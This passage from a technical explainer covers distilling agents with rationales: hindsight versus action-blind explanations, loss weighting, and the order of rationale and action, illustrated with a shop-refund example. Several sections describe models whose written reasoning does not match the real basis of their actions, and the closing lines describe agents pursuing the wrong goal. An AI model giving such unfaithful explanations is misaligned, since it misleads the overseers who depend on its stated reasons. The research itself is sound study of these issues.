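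VLM is a vision-language model, which reads images and text, and o, t and a stand for observation, thought and action. The model has to explain the final action, aₙ. The prompt encourages reasoning such as dividing a task into parts, noticing when a part is complete and recovering from errors.

Qin and colleagues object that a thought written in this way may fit the action "only by coincidence". The model is given the action before it writes the thought, which can bias the thought towards that action. Suppose the clerk refunded the lamp straight after looking up the order. A teacher that is shown the refund will explain why it was due, but the same teacher might have read the refund rules first if it had not been shown the refund. The hindsight rationale would then justify a step that the teacher's own reasoning would not have produced.

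The UI-TARS developers' alternative is to hide the recorded action, aₙ, from the model that writes the thoughts. An early version of UI-TARS receives the task and the history up to observation oₙ, and generates several pairs of thought and action. The developers keep a thought if its action matches aₙ. This method involves no larger teacher, because the model that writes the thoughts is an earlier version of the student.

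A model that writes a thought and then chooses the recorded action may have chosen it for another reason, so Qin and colleagues go too far in concluding that such reasoning "aligns causally" with the action. A model can also match the recorded action by luck. If the only options are to approve or refuse a refund, a model that guesses at random will match the clerk at least once in eight attempts 99.6% of the time. If the clerk approved, the thought "The lamp was cheap, so I approve" would pass even if the price was irrelevant. Hiding the action from the model removes only one cause of unfaithful rationales.

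### Why hard steps drop out

An action-blind rationale exists only if the model finds the recorded action by itself. If it does so with probability p in each attempt, the probability of at least one match in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table shows the result for 8 and 32 attempts:

| Chance of a match in one attempt | At least one match in 8 | At least one match in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
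| 30% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 57% | 97% |
| 2% | 15% | 48% |

If the model gets a step right 30% of the time, that step has a 94% chance of receiving a rationale within 8 attempts. A step it gets right 2% of the time has about a 15% chance, and would need about 140 attempts to reach 94%. Suppose 900 of 1,000 recorded steps are of the 30% kind and 100 are of the 2% kind. After 8 attempts at each, about 848 of the easier steps and 15 of the harder ones have a rationale, so the harder steps make up 10% of the recorded steps but under 2% of those with a rationale.

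Yang and colleagues use a filter with a similar effect, even though their rationales are written in hindsight. They have an 8-billion-parameter model predict the action for each step ten times, and discard the step if fewer than three predictions match the record. A step that the model gets right 30% of the time has a 62% chance of being kept, while a step it gets right 2% of the time has a chance below one in a thousand. This filter and a check on click positions reduced the dataset from about 170,000 steps to 81,000.

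Losing these steps is sometimes an advantage. Agreement may be low because the step is difficult, because the recorded action was a mistake, or because the action depended on something outside the record. Suppose a clerk refused to refund a 12-day-old lamp because the customer had admitted on the phone to breaking it. A model that sees only the order and the 30-day rule will approve the refund every time, so the step drops out. A hindsight prompt would instead produce a false reason for the refusal. Agreement alone cannot distinguish such cases from difficult steps that the student needs to learn.

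### The cost of showing the answer

Showing the model the correct answer, as STaR does, brings the difficult cases back into the training data. Lee and colleagues tested how this affects the data. They had Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, write solutions to mathematics problems under two prompts. One prompt gave only the problem, and the other also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that would arrive at it. They kept solutions with a correct final answer, and only for the 935 problems that had one under both prompts. They then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B in the same way, one on each set of solutions.

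Both students then took tests without seeing any answers. The scores, in percent, are averages over three training runs:

| Test | Trained on solutions written without the answer | Trained on solutions written with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| Minerva (university science) | 48.7 | 38.5 |
| AIME 2024–2025 (olympiad level) | 71.7 | 44.4 |

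Before this training, the model had scored 95.2% on MATH-500. Training it on solutions it had written without seeing the answer barely changed that score, but training it on solutions written with the answer in view lowered it by 16 points. The second kind of training did not lower scores on the easiest of the test's five difficulty levels, but it lowered scores on the hardest two by 21.4 and 18.9 points. Every solution in both sets had a correct final answer, so the usual filter for correct answers could not have detected the problem.

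The solutions written with the answer in view were also shorter. To test whether length was the cause, Lee and colleagues cut each solution written without seeing the answer to the length of its counterpart, keeping the correct answer at the end. A student trained on these shortened solutions still scored 95.0%.

Most of the loss in the student's accuracy came from the instruction given to the model. Lee and colleagues showed the model the answer under each of three instructions. When it was told to derive the answer from scratch and reveal it only at the end, the resulting student scored 90.7% on MATH-500. With two more neutral instructions, which they call "final-check" and "out-of-band", the scores were 93.7% and 94.3%.

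Among the agent prompts, the one from He and colleagues closely resembles the harmful instruction because it asks Claude to recreate the thinking behind a given action. Yang and colleagues also ask GPT-4.1 to explain a given action, but they tell it to reason step by step from the screen and allow it to disagree. Their prompt may therefore do less harm, although Lee and colleagues did not test prompts for agents.

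### Answers that come too early

Lee and colleagues looked for a sign of the problem in the solutions themselves. They counted how many stated the correct answer within the first fifth of the reasoning:

early-answer rate = (solutions whose first mention of the answer comes in the first 20%) / (all solutions)

The rate was 26.6% for solutions written without the answer and 47.4% for those written with it. With the instruction to derive the answer first, it was 36.0%. The 26.6% rate is well above zero partly because some problems have answers that are easy to find early.

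The students also learned to state their final answers early. On new problems, without being shown the answer, the student trained on solutions written without access to the answer did so in 36.5% of cases, compared with 48.7% for the student trained on solutions written with the answer in view. The second student also wrote longer solutions, even though it had trained on shorter ones, and it failed to produce an answer within the length limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the first. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the second student having learned to argue towards a known result rather than search for an unknown one.

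They tested this explanation by dividing the 935 solutions written with the answer in view. In 438 of them the answer came early, and in 497 it came later or not at all before the final line. In one training run, students trained on the two groups scored 64.2% and 86.2% on MATH-500. The two groups might simply have contained different problems, so Lee and colleagues also trained students on the answer-blind solutions to the same problems. These scored 94.0% and 94.8%. The difference attributable to the early answers was therefore

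(86.2 − 64.2) − (94.8 − 94.0) = 21.2 points

It averaged 16.9 points over three runs. Removing the solutions with early answers would undo much of the damage, but the student trained on the remaining solutions still scored 8.6 points below its answer-blind counterpart.

In an even smaller change, Lee and colleagues deleted from each of the 438 solutions only the line that first stated the answer, typically 1.4% of the text. This raised the student's score from 64.2% to 88.8%. The result supports their view that early answers do harm, but it is harder to reconcile with the idea that the whole solution is a justification worked backward from the answer, because most of the remaining text must have been usable for training.

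Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight models from four families. The more a model's early-answer rate rose when given the answers, the more accuracy it lost after training, with a correlation of 0.96. With only eight models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.79 to 0.99. Before training Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron-8B, they used the early-answer rate to predict a loss of 17.4 points, and they then measured a loss of 17.6. They excluded a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, because both of its trained versions almost stopped producing answers.

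### Other teachers, code and multiple choice

In the main experiment, the model learned from its own solutions, but the loss also appeared in distillation, where a different model is the teacher. When Llama-Nemotron-8B wrote the solutions for Qwen3-8B, showing the teacher the answers lowered the student's MATH-500 score from 94.0% to 79.2%. With GLM-Z1-9B as the teacher, the score fell from 93.0% to 82.8%. The result was much less stable for a small student. Qwen3-1.7B lost 6.9 points on average when it learned from Qwen3-8B, but two of the three runs showed losses of 16.8 and 4.0 points and the other showed a gain of 0.2.

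Lee and colleagues also tried the milder procedure from STaR, in which the model sees the answer only for problems it has failed. Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% after training only on solutions it wrote without seeing the answer, which left out the failed problems. It scored 91.2% when those problems were added, with solutions written after seeing the answer. For a weaker model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the scores were 92.2% and 90.7%.

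For programming, the model saw a reference solution instead of an answer, and the filter kept only programs that passed their tests. The student's success rate fell from 68.3% to 58.8% on MBPP+ and from 72.8% to 63.6% on HumanEval+, two sets of short programming tasks. Results varied considerably between runs, but the success rate fell on both sets in every run.

There was no clear loss on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the student trained on answer-blind solutions scored 37.6% and the other student scored 40.2%. On a sample from MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, they scored 54.8% and 54.0% respectively. Lee and colleagues argue that the harm affects tasks in which the student has to derive an answer, whereas these tests require it to select an option.

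The experiment shows only that the damage did not spread from mathematics to multiple-choice questions, because the students in this comparison had trained on the same mathematics solutions as before. Testing whether hindsight rationales are harmless for choices would require training a student on hindsight rationales for choices.

### From answers to agent steps

Whether an agent's performance would suffer in the same way probably depends on the kind of step. Some steps resemble a derivation. Suppose the shop keeps 15% of the price when a customer has opened the box, and the clerk refunded $29.75 for the $35 lamp. A hindsight rationale might begin "I should refund $29.75" and then explain the deduction. The student would learn to name an amount before calculating it, which Lee and colleagues found harmful. Agents that act by writing code are even closer to what Lee and colleagues tested.

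Other steps resemble a choice among a few options, such as whether to pay or escalate, or which of five buttons to click. The screen or the list of tools already shows the possible actions, so naming one early skips little work and may do less harm. But some choices depend on a long chain of reasoning. Deciding whether to escalate, for example, might require comparing three orders, two rules and a delivery date.

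Agent rationales are also much shorter. The typical answer-blind solution in Lee and colleagues' main experiment had about 25,000 characters of reasoning, whereas Yang and colleagues' rationales average 210 tokens, roughly a long paragraph. An early-answer rate based on the first fifth of the text means little when that fifth is a single sentence. Developers could instead compare how often a rationale names the action before giving any supporting fact.

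The student's starting ability matters too. Qwen3-8B could already solve nearly all of MATH-500, so training could lower its score much more than raise it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started at 79.6% and reached 89.7% after training on answer-blind solutions, but only 82.4% after training on solutions written with the answers. Hindsight solutions still improved the model, but by much less. Small agents usually start much lower, so hindsight rationales could help them and still be the worse option. The small improvement that He and colleagues found with human trajectories and hindsight thoughts fits this pattern, but they did not compare it with training on actions alone.

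A direct test would train three students on the same recorded trajectories and action labels. One would train on the labels alone, another with hindsight rationales and a third with action-blind rationales, and all three would then attempt unfamiliar tasks. The third student would lack rationales for most of the hard steps, so for a fair comparison, the second would have to receive rationales only for the steps where the third has them.

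A step without a usable rationale can still be used to train the student on its action label. Qin and colleagues trained on the original trajectories without thoughts alongside the versions with thoughts. A developer could likewise use action-blind rationales for steps where the model finds the recorded action, and train on the label alone for the rest. The training data would then include the clerk's difficult decisions as well as the easy ones. But most of the difficult ones would have no stated reason, even though a reason would be most useful there because several rules may fit the label.

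## What the student is trained to predict

The student learns to predict the rationale and the action as one text, token by token, however the developer obtained them. At each position, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that comes next in the text. The loss, which measures the student's error, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A token given a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the loss, and a token given 10% adds 2.30.

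### The loss for a rationale and an action

Let x be the situation (the task and the history up to the latest observation), r the rationale and a the action. The probability of writing both is the probability of the rationale multiplied by the probability of the action after that rationale. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

−log p(r, a | x) = −log p(r | x) − log p(a | x, r)

At the last step of the lamp refund, the student has read the order and the refund rules. The rationale loss, −log p(r | x), is low if the student is likely to write "The order is 12 days old and the limit is 30 days, so I approve." Training on this loss teaches the student which facts to pick out and what to conclude from them. The action loss, −log p(a | x, r), is low if the student is likely to follow that sentence with issue_refund(1042, 35). Because "so I approve" already determines which tool to call, the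 student mainly has to copy the order number and the amount into the right format. In action-only training, the loss is −log p(a | x), and the student has to predict the refund call without a rationale.

The action loss always uses the teacher's rationale, but at run time the student has to act on its own. Its probability of choosing action a is then a sum over all the rationales it might write:

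p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · p(a | x, r)

Suppose the student writes a sound rationale 80% of the time, and acts correctly 95% of the time after a sound rationale and 20% of the time after a faulty one. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 80%, but it would score 95% on a test that supplied the teacher's rationales.

The formula does not require the action to depend on the rationale, so a student that chooses actions based on price can still achieve a low loss.

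### Leaving out the observations

A trajectory also contains observations, such as "Desk lamp, $35, bought 12 days ago". Developers normally keep these in the student's input but exclude them from the loss. Software supplies the observations at run time, so the student never has to write them. The student also cannot infer the purchase date before the database returns it, so training it to predict the date would reward it for memorising order 1042. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training with reinforcement learning, warns that skipping this step trains the model to produce a search engine's output as though it were the model's own choice. *Structured Agent Distillation for Large Language Model Agents* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) adds that leaving observations out keeps the student from overfitting to fixed text from the environment.

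*Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) tested the convention of not training students to predict observations. The students trained on 50,000 terminal trajectories, in which observations, the terminal's responses, made up about 45% of the tokens. One version of each student learned only the teacher's reasoning and commands, while another also learned to predict the observations. Predicting observations brought no immediate benefit on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks. The 4-billion-parameter student solved 4.5% of tasks per attempt without observation prediction and 4.4% with it, and the 8-billion-parameter student solved 9.2% without it and 7.9% with it.

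The benefit of learning to predict observations came after further training by reinforcement learning, so a developer who stops after imitation has little reason to include them. After reinforcement learning, the smaller student solved 7.2% of tasks if it had learned to predict observations and 5.6% if it had not. The larger student was still slightly worse per attempt if it had learned to predict them (11.0% against 12.3%), but it solved more tasks at least once in 16 attempts (27.0% against 23.6%). Zhang and colleagues also found that standard training made the student worse at predicting the terminal's responses.

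### Long rationales and short actions

When observations are excluded from the loss, the remaining tokens belong to the rationale or the action, and the rationale is usually much longer. Yang and colleagues' rationales average 210 tokens per step. If an action takes 20 tokens, rationale tokens make up 210 of the 230 terms in the loss, or 91%. The student could therefore lower its average loss considerably by imitating the teacher's phrasing while learning little about the action. This matters because one wrong digit in a coordinate can make a click miss its button, while many wordings of a rationale are equally good.

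A developer can correct the imbalance by multiplying the loss on each action token by a weight w. With nᵣ rationale tokens and nₐ action tokens, the rationale's share becomes

nᵣ / (nᵣ + w · nₐ)

The rationale's share is one half when w · nₐ = nᵣ, which gives w = nᵣ / nₐ = 210 / 20 = 10.5. A weight of 2 would lower the share from 91% to 84%, and a weight of 4 would lower it to 72%.

The balancing weight depends heavily on the form of the actions. Each action in Yang and colleagues' data includes a short description of the operation and the coordinates. Their 3-billion-parameter students wrote about 70 tokens when they answered without a rationale. With 70 action tokens, the rationale's share would be 75% and the balancing weight would be 3.

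Token counts are also only a rough guide to their influence. Suppose the student gives every rationale token a probability of 70% and every action token 90%. The 210 rationale tokens then add 74.9 to the loss and the 20 action tokens add 2.1, so the rationale accounts for 97% of it. Equalising the two would take a weight of about 36 on the action tokens. But many action tokens, such as brackets or the name of the only sensible tool, are easy to predict, so weighting them more heavily gains little. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) uses a finer rule for reinforcement learning, which gives less weight to reasoning tokens and more to the action tokens the model is uncertain about.

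Liu and colleagues compute separate losses for reasoning and actions, but they sum the terms in each and give both sums a weight of 1, so a longer rationale still contributes more terms. They argue that the separation helps anyway because each loss compares the student and teacher over its own set of tokens. This assumes that reasoning and actions use different tokens, but an object's name can easily occur in both.

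Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, removed the rationale loss. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on coding trajectories in which 83% of the tokens were context, 11% were the teacher's reasoning and under 6% were actions. They applied the imitation loss only to the action tokens. The teacher's reasoning stayed in the input, and a penalty kept the probability the model gave to this reasoning close to its original value. In terms of the formula above, they trained p(a | x, r) and tried to keep p(r | x) unchanged.

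Sandha and colleagues' finished model solved 69.1% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with the 60.7% reported by the original model's developer. The loss alone doesn't explain the gain, because they also used a method to keep small changes from disappearing when they rounded the parameters for release. With the same loss but without that method, the model scored 63.5%, while the untrained model scored 63.3% in the same test set-up. Their approach also requires a model that already reasons well. A small student that can't yet work out which refund rule applies would learn nothing from the teacher's explanation.

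### Training for precise clicks

Yang and colleagues studied the imbalance in agents that operate phones and websites. On ScreenSpot-v2, where a model must click on a described element in a screenshot, accuracy fell as the model's response got longer, both before and after training on rationales. Harder screenshots could have caused both the long responses and the misses, so the researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter model in different ways on the same steps. Training on the full rationales lowered its click accuracy substantially, while training on the actions alone lowered it only slightly.

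Their remedy has two parts. They include every step twice, once with its rationale and once with only the action. They also give more weight to the action tokens, and the most weight to the coordinates. If a stands for the action without its coordinates and g for the coordinates, the loss for a step is

−[log p(r | x) + 2 log p(a | x, r) + 4 log p(g | x, r, a)] / (nᵣ + 2nₐ + 4n_g)

The denominator is the weighted number of tokens, so long and short examples count equally. For examples without a rationale, r is empty. The mixed dataset was twice as large, but students trained on it went through it once and the others went through theirs twice, so the students on the mixed data got no more training.

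A student trained on both kinds of example can write a rationale first or act immediately, depending on the prompt. The table gives click accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2, in percent:

| Training | 3 billion, rationale first | 3 billion, action only | 7 billion, rationale first | 7 billion, action only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales in every example | 73.4 | – | 79.0 | – |
| Mixed examples | 73.8 | 79.4 | 81.4 | 85.6 |
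| Mixed examples and weights | 76.2 | 81.0 | 83.4 | 86.8 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 83.4 | 83.2 | 89.3 | 88.5 |

After training on mixed examples, the smaller student was 5.6 points more accurate when it skipped the rationale than when it wrote one. The student used the same parameters in both modes, so the imbalance in the training loss can't be the whole explanation. Writing about 200 tokens between looking at the screenshot and choosing a point also reduced accuracy. Weighting the loss improved accuracy in both modes, but most of the gap between them remained.

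Reinforcement learning closed the gap. The student wrote its own rationale and action, and received a reward if the action matched the recorded one and the click fell inside the right element. This may have helped because the student learned to act after its own rationales, whereas in imitation it had learned to act after GPT-4.1's.

### Results on phones and websites

A precise click is useful only if it is the right next step. Yang and colleagues therefore tested the 3-billion-parameter student on recorded steps from websites and phones, where it had to match the recorded action. They also ran it on AndroidWorld, in which an agent has up to 20 steps to complete a task in working phone apps. The figures are percentages:

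| Training | Recorded web steps | Recorded phone steps | AndroidWorld tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 36.4 | 3.5 |
| Actions only, with weights | 35.2 | 40.2 | 5.2 |
| Rationales in every example | 28.5 | 45.7 | 5.2 |
| Mixed examples | 30.2 | 45.5 | 11.3 |
| Mixed examples and weights | 32.0 | 44.5 | 13.0 |
| Mixed examples and weights, no rationale at run time | 37.1 | 42.7 | 8.7 |
| Mixed examples and weights, then reinforcement learning | 42.7 | 55.8 | 25.2 |
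| Actions only, then reinforcement learning | 43.4 | 48.7 | 12.2 |

The AndroidWorld scores are multiples of 0.87, which corresponds to one task in 115. The model completed six tasks when trained on actions alone, and also six when every example included a rationale. Mixing the two kinds of example raised this to 13, and adding the weights raised it to 15. Most of the gain therefore came from the mixture, and the two extra tasks from the weights could easily be chance.

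Rationales were more useful in AndroidWorld than on recorded web steps, where the student did better without them. In AndroidWorld, the student continues from the results of its own actions, while a recorded step starts from a history that somebody else produced. The student with mixed examples and weights completed 15 AndroidWorld tasks when it wrote rationales and 10 when it didn't.

Yang and colleagues trained four students with the complete method, including reinforcement learning. Besides AndroidWorld, they used WebArena-Lite-v2, which runs copies of websites on a local computer, and Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites. The table gives success rates before and after training, in percent:

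| Student | AndroidWorld | WebArena-Lite-v2 | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 3.5 → 25.2 | 0.8 → 16.7 | 4.8 → 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 7.8 → 29.6 | 4.9 → 22.6 | 15.8 → 25.5 |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | 27.0 → 42.6 | 11.9 → 24.4 | 21.7 → 25.7 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 30.4 → 42.6 | 15.3 → 26.6 | 19.3 → 28.0 |

The gains on websites are notable because only 14.3% of the steps used for imitation came from the web. The results for live websites are less certain than the others. Two models judged whether each attempt succeeded, and the table shows the average of their results. The trained 8-billion-parameter student's success rate was 19.3% according to one judge and 36.7% according to the other.

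Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. For the 3-billion-parameter student on AndroidWorld, imitation with mixed examples and weights added 9.5 points, and reinforcement learning added another 12.2. Reinforcement learning without the mixed examples and weights reached 20.9%, which is 4.3 points, or five tasks, below the finished agent.

### Predicting the action and the rationale separately

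Yang and colleagues' examples without rationales still share a dataset with examples in which the rationale leads to the action. An older method separates the two completely. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, trained small models to answer questions with the help of rationales from Google's PaLM. They put a marker in front of each question. After the marker "label", the student had to give the answer, and after the marker "rationale", it had to give the explanation. With the answer in the place of the action a, the combined loss is

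−log p(a | x) − λ log p(r | x)

A developer can adjust λ to set how much the rationale counts relative to the answer. The student never reads the rationale when it predicts the answer, so the rationale can affect the answer only through the parameters that both tasks share, for example by making the student better at recognising relevant facts.

Hsieh and colleagues compared this with training the student to write the rationale and then the answer as one sequence. The student had 220 million parameters. Two of the four datasets, e-SNLI and ANLI, ask whether one statement follows from another, CommonsenseQA asks about everyday knowledge, and SVAMP contains simple arithmetic problems. Accuracy is in percent:

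| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 88.4 | 43.6 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| Rationale and answer in one sequence | 88.9 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Two separate tasks | 89.5 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |

When the student was trained to predict the rationale and the answer in one sequence, the rationales hardly helped and sometimes lowered accuracy slightly. When it was trained to predict them as separate tasks, the rationales improved accuracy on every dataset, by 6.0 points on ANLI and by 1.1 to 2.9 points on the others. Training on separate tasks also required fewer examples. With an eighth of the e-SNLI data, the student did better than one trained on the answers alone from the full dataset.

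A refund agent would learn to predict the next tool call and, as a separate task, to explain what the shop's rules require. A supervisor could ask the trained agent for both, but the agent would produce them independently. It might therefore refuse a refund and, when asked for a rationale, explain why the customer was entitled to the refund.

### Rationale before or after the action

A developer who wants the explanation to refer to the chosen action can keep both in one sequence and put the action first. The loss then splits differently:

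−log p(a, r | x) = −log p(a | x) − log p(r | x, a)

The student learns to choose the action from the situation alone, as in action-only training, and then to justify it. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, compared the two orders on three sets of multiple-choice questions. CommonsenseQA was one of them, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and QuaRel asks about physical comparisons, such as which of two surfaces has more friction. The students were GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, and a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral wrote the rationales. They also trained students on rationales with the tokens in shuffled order. These are the average accuracies of the three students, in percent:

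| Training | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 66.5 | 58.4 | 69.8 |
| Rationale before the answer | 69.5 | 66.4 | 73.7 |
| Rationale after the answer | 72.0 | 70.6 | 76.9 |
| Shuffled rationale before the answer | 26.6 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
| Shuffled rationale after the answer | 71.0 | 69.0 | 76.0 |

Every student scored higher on every set when the rationale came after the answer rather than before it, by 0.5 to 9.0 points. Shuffling a rationale placed after the answer lowered scores by at most 3.0 points. Shuffling one placed before the answer lowered scores much more. On QuaRel, where each question has two options, all three students then scored below the 50% or so expected from guessing.

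The asymmetry arises because a student trained to give its rationale first must write one at run time before it can answer. After training on shuffled rationales, it writes a jumble and then has to answer from it. When Wadhwa and colleagues instead replaced most of the rationale tokens with a mask symbol, students often kept writing mask symbols until they reached the length limit. A student trained to give its rationale last answers before writing it, so a garbled rationale can't affect the answer.

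Even a shuffled rationale contains useful words. Keeping only the 15 tokens that most influenced the answer, out of an average of 36, worked about as well as keeping the full text. Replacing the rationale with 15 words similar in meaning to the answer brought almost no gain, so the useful words apparently have to connect the question to the answer.

The experiment was not an entirely fair test of reasoning before the answer. Wadhwa and colleagues showed the teacher the correct answer, so it wrote its rationales in hindsight, and their sample rationale begins "The answer is B because". A student that learns to begin this way has to choose an answer before giving any reason, which is the pattern that Lee and colleagues found harmful in mathematics.

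*Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) reports a result similar to Wadhwa and colleagues' for a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about videos. In its experiment, rationales before the answer degraded performance, and rationales of one or two sentences after the answer brought strong gains. Both experiments used multiple-choice questions, so neither covers steps that need a calculation, such as working out a partial refund.

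Agents also have to make many decisions in a row. On AndroidWorld, the same student completed a third fewer tasks without rationales before its actions, which is evidence for including them. Yang and colleagues did not train a student to write rationales after its actions, so the results don't show how such a student would compare.

### Cost and explanation at run time

If the student writes the action before the rationale, the software can stop generation after the action and carry it out. With 210 rationale tokens and 20 action tokens per step, this cuts a 15-step task from 3,450 generated tokens to 300. Reading the screenshot and history takes the same compute either way, so total compute falls by a smaller proportion. Hsieh and colleagues' two-task student can also skip the rationale, as can a student trained on mixed examples. Yang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter student with mixed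 examples and weights wrote an average of 68 tokens per click without a rationale and 200 with one. A developer could skip the rationale for simple clicks and ask for one when the agent has to choose between courses of action.

The order also limits what a rationale can explain, because a student that has already written issue_refund(1042, 35) can't have based that call on the sentence it writes next. The sentence is a hindsight rationale for the student's own action, and a student that based its call on the price could write the same sentence.

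A rationale written before the action can influence it, though the student may have leaned towards that action from the start. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) measured this in a student that writes a rationale and then answers four-option medical questions. Before writing any of the rationale, the student assigned an average probability of 0.64 to the answer it eventually chose, down from 0.75 before distillation. During the rationale, that probability fell to an average low of 0.49, compared with 0.69 before distillation. The student therefore usually had a clear preference before it began to explain, but its choice was not yet settled.

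If the student writes its rationale before acting, a developer can also edit the rationale to test whether it affects the action. For example, if the student wrote that the order was 12 days old, the developer can change that to 45 days, let the student continue, and see whether it still issues the refund. This test doesn't work when the rationale comes after the action, because the student has already issued the refund by then.

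## How reasons can help the student generalise

In the experiment by Wadhwa and colleagues, rationales helped most when students wrote them after the answer, too late to influence it. At least part of the benefit must therefore arise during training. Researchers have proposed four mechanisms. Rationales may give the student more information per example, show which of several rules that fit the same actions is right, improve the student's internal representation of the situation, or give the student more computation before it acts. Only the last requires the student to write rationales at run time.

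### More information per example

From an approval alone, the student can learn only that the shop's rule allows this refund, and many wrong rules would allow it too. Far fewer wrong rules would also produce the sentence "The order is 12 days old and the limit is 30 days." *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) uses this difference in a formula for the number of examples a learner needs. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that accompanies an answer.

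In their model, the learner has a set H of candidate rules, one of which, h*, is correct. Every rule turns a situation x into a rationale and an action. For a wrong rule h, they define

I(h*, h) = −log P[h and h* give the same rationale and the same action for x]

The logarithm is natural, and x is a random situation from the training source. The CoT information I is the smallest of these values among the bad rules, meaning those that choose the wrong action in more than a fraction ε of situations. It measures how quickly the bad rule that is hardest to detect can be ruled out using examples.

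The formula follows in a few steps. A bad rule agrees with the correct one on a single example with probability at most e^(−I), and on m independent examples with probability at most e^(−mI). As there are at most |H| bad rules, the probability that any of them fits all m examples is at most |H| · e^(−mI). To keep this below a chosen limit δ, the learner needs

m = (log |H| + log(1/δ)) / I

With action labels alone, a bad rule agrees with the correct one with probability at most 1 − ε, so ε replaces I in the formula. Adding reasons changes the main term from log |H| / ε to log |H| / I.

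Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rules, the student may choose the wrong action in at most 5% of situations, and I is 0.5. This value means that the hardest bad rule reproduces both the rationale and the action in 61% of situations. The required numbers of examples are:

| | Action labels alone | Labels and rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Main term only | 6.91 / 0.05 ≈ 138 | 6.91 / 0.5 ≈ 14 |
| With 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) | 9.90 / 0.05 ≈ 198 | 9.90 / 0.5 ≈ 20 |

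The more the rationales reveal about the rule behind the actions, the fewer examples the student needs. Rationales unrelated to the actions don't reduce the number at all, but if each one stated the complete rule, a single example would be enough.

Altabaa and colleagues checked the formula on small artificial problems. In one, the learner had to work out the rules of a simple machine that reads a string of ten symbols, changes its internal state after each symbol, and then accepts or rejects the string. The rationale was the list of states. The formula predicted that learners given the rationale would need 600 times fewer examples, and in simulations they needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer. Showing the learner only the first few states gave much of the benefit, and each further state added less. On a second problem, the formula predicted six times fewer examples, and the measured reduction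 was about fivefold.

The researchers also extended the formula to data in which only some examples have rationales. If there are γ examples without a rationale for each one with a rationale, the number needed with rationales is

m = (log |H| + log(1/δ)) / (γε + I)

With the numbers above and γ = 10, the main term gives about 7 examples if they have rationales and 69 if they don't, so each bare label counts as a tenth of an example with a rationale. This is encouraging for developers who have rationales for only some of their recorded steps. But the formula assumes that both kinds of example come from the same source, whereas action-blind rationales come mostly from easy steps.

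*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proves that, for certain classes of rules, if the learner sees all of the reasoning, the number of examples it needs does not depend on the reasoning's length.

### When the rationale is not a trace of the rule

All these savings depend on the assumption that a single rule in H produces every action and rationale in the data. Each rationale must show the steps that this rule, which the student is meant to learn, actually takes to reach the action.

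The teacher need not have followed those steps itself. If politeness influences its action but the reason it gives is the 30-day limit, the assumption fails only when the action contradicts that limit.

If the assumption holds, rationales never increase the number of examples needed, because I is at least as large as ε. If it fails, they can make learning worse. Altabaa and colleagues describe a case in which one candidate rule fits all the actions, but no rule ever reproduces a rationale. A learner that scores rationale and action together would count every rule as wrong on every example and have no basis for choosing between them. A learner that ignored the rationales would find the right rule from the actions.

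Rationales that consistently cite the wrong rule are also harmful. If the teacher cited the price for every order, the student would reject the age rule as quickly as it would otherwise have rejected the price rule.

Even a capable teacher model may write invalid reasoning traces. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that training a model to reach correct answers encourages reasoning that helps it do so, but does not ensure that the written reasoning is a valid derivation.

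The formula also assumes that each rule gives exactly one rationale for each situation, but a real teacher can state the 30-day rule in many ways. The choice of wording adds no information about the rule, so a 210-token rationale may contain little more useful information than "12 days, limit 30".

Even with true traces, the student may learn one rule for writing and another for acting, as when it writes about dates but decides by price. Altabaa and colleagues include this possibility as a special case. If H contains every combination of a way of writing rationales and a way of choosing actions, the student needs as many examples with rationales as with labels alone. A rationale can improve the student's actions only if something in the student, or in the way it trains, links its rationales to its actions.

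### Choosing between rules that fit the same actions

Labels alone cannot separate the age rule from the price rule, because both fit every order in the refund data. Altabaa and colleagues have a version of their measure for cases where the examples come from the training data but a bad rule is one that fails on the test data. With labels alone, the measure for the price rule is −log 1 = 0, so no number of examples is enough to exclude it. If the rationale cites the purchase date, it differs from the sentence the price rule would have produced, and one example can be enough to exclude that rule.

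*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in all the training situations. An agent trained in such an environment may carry its skills into a new situation but use them for the wrong goal.

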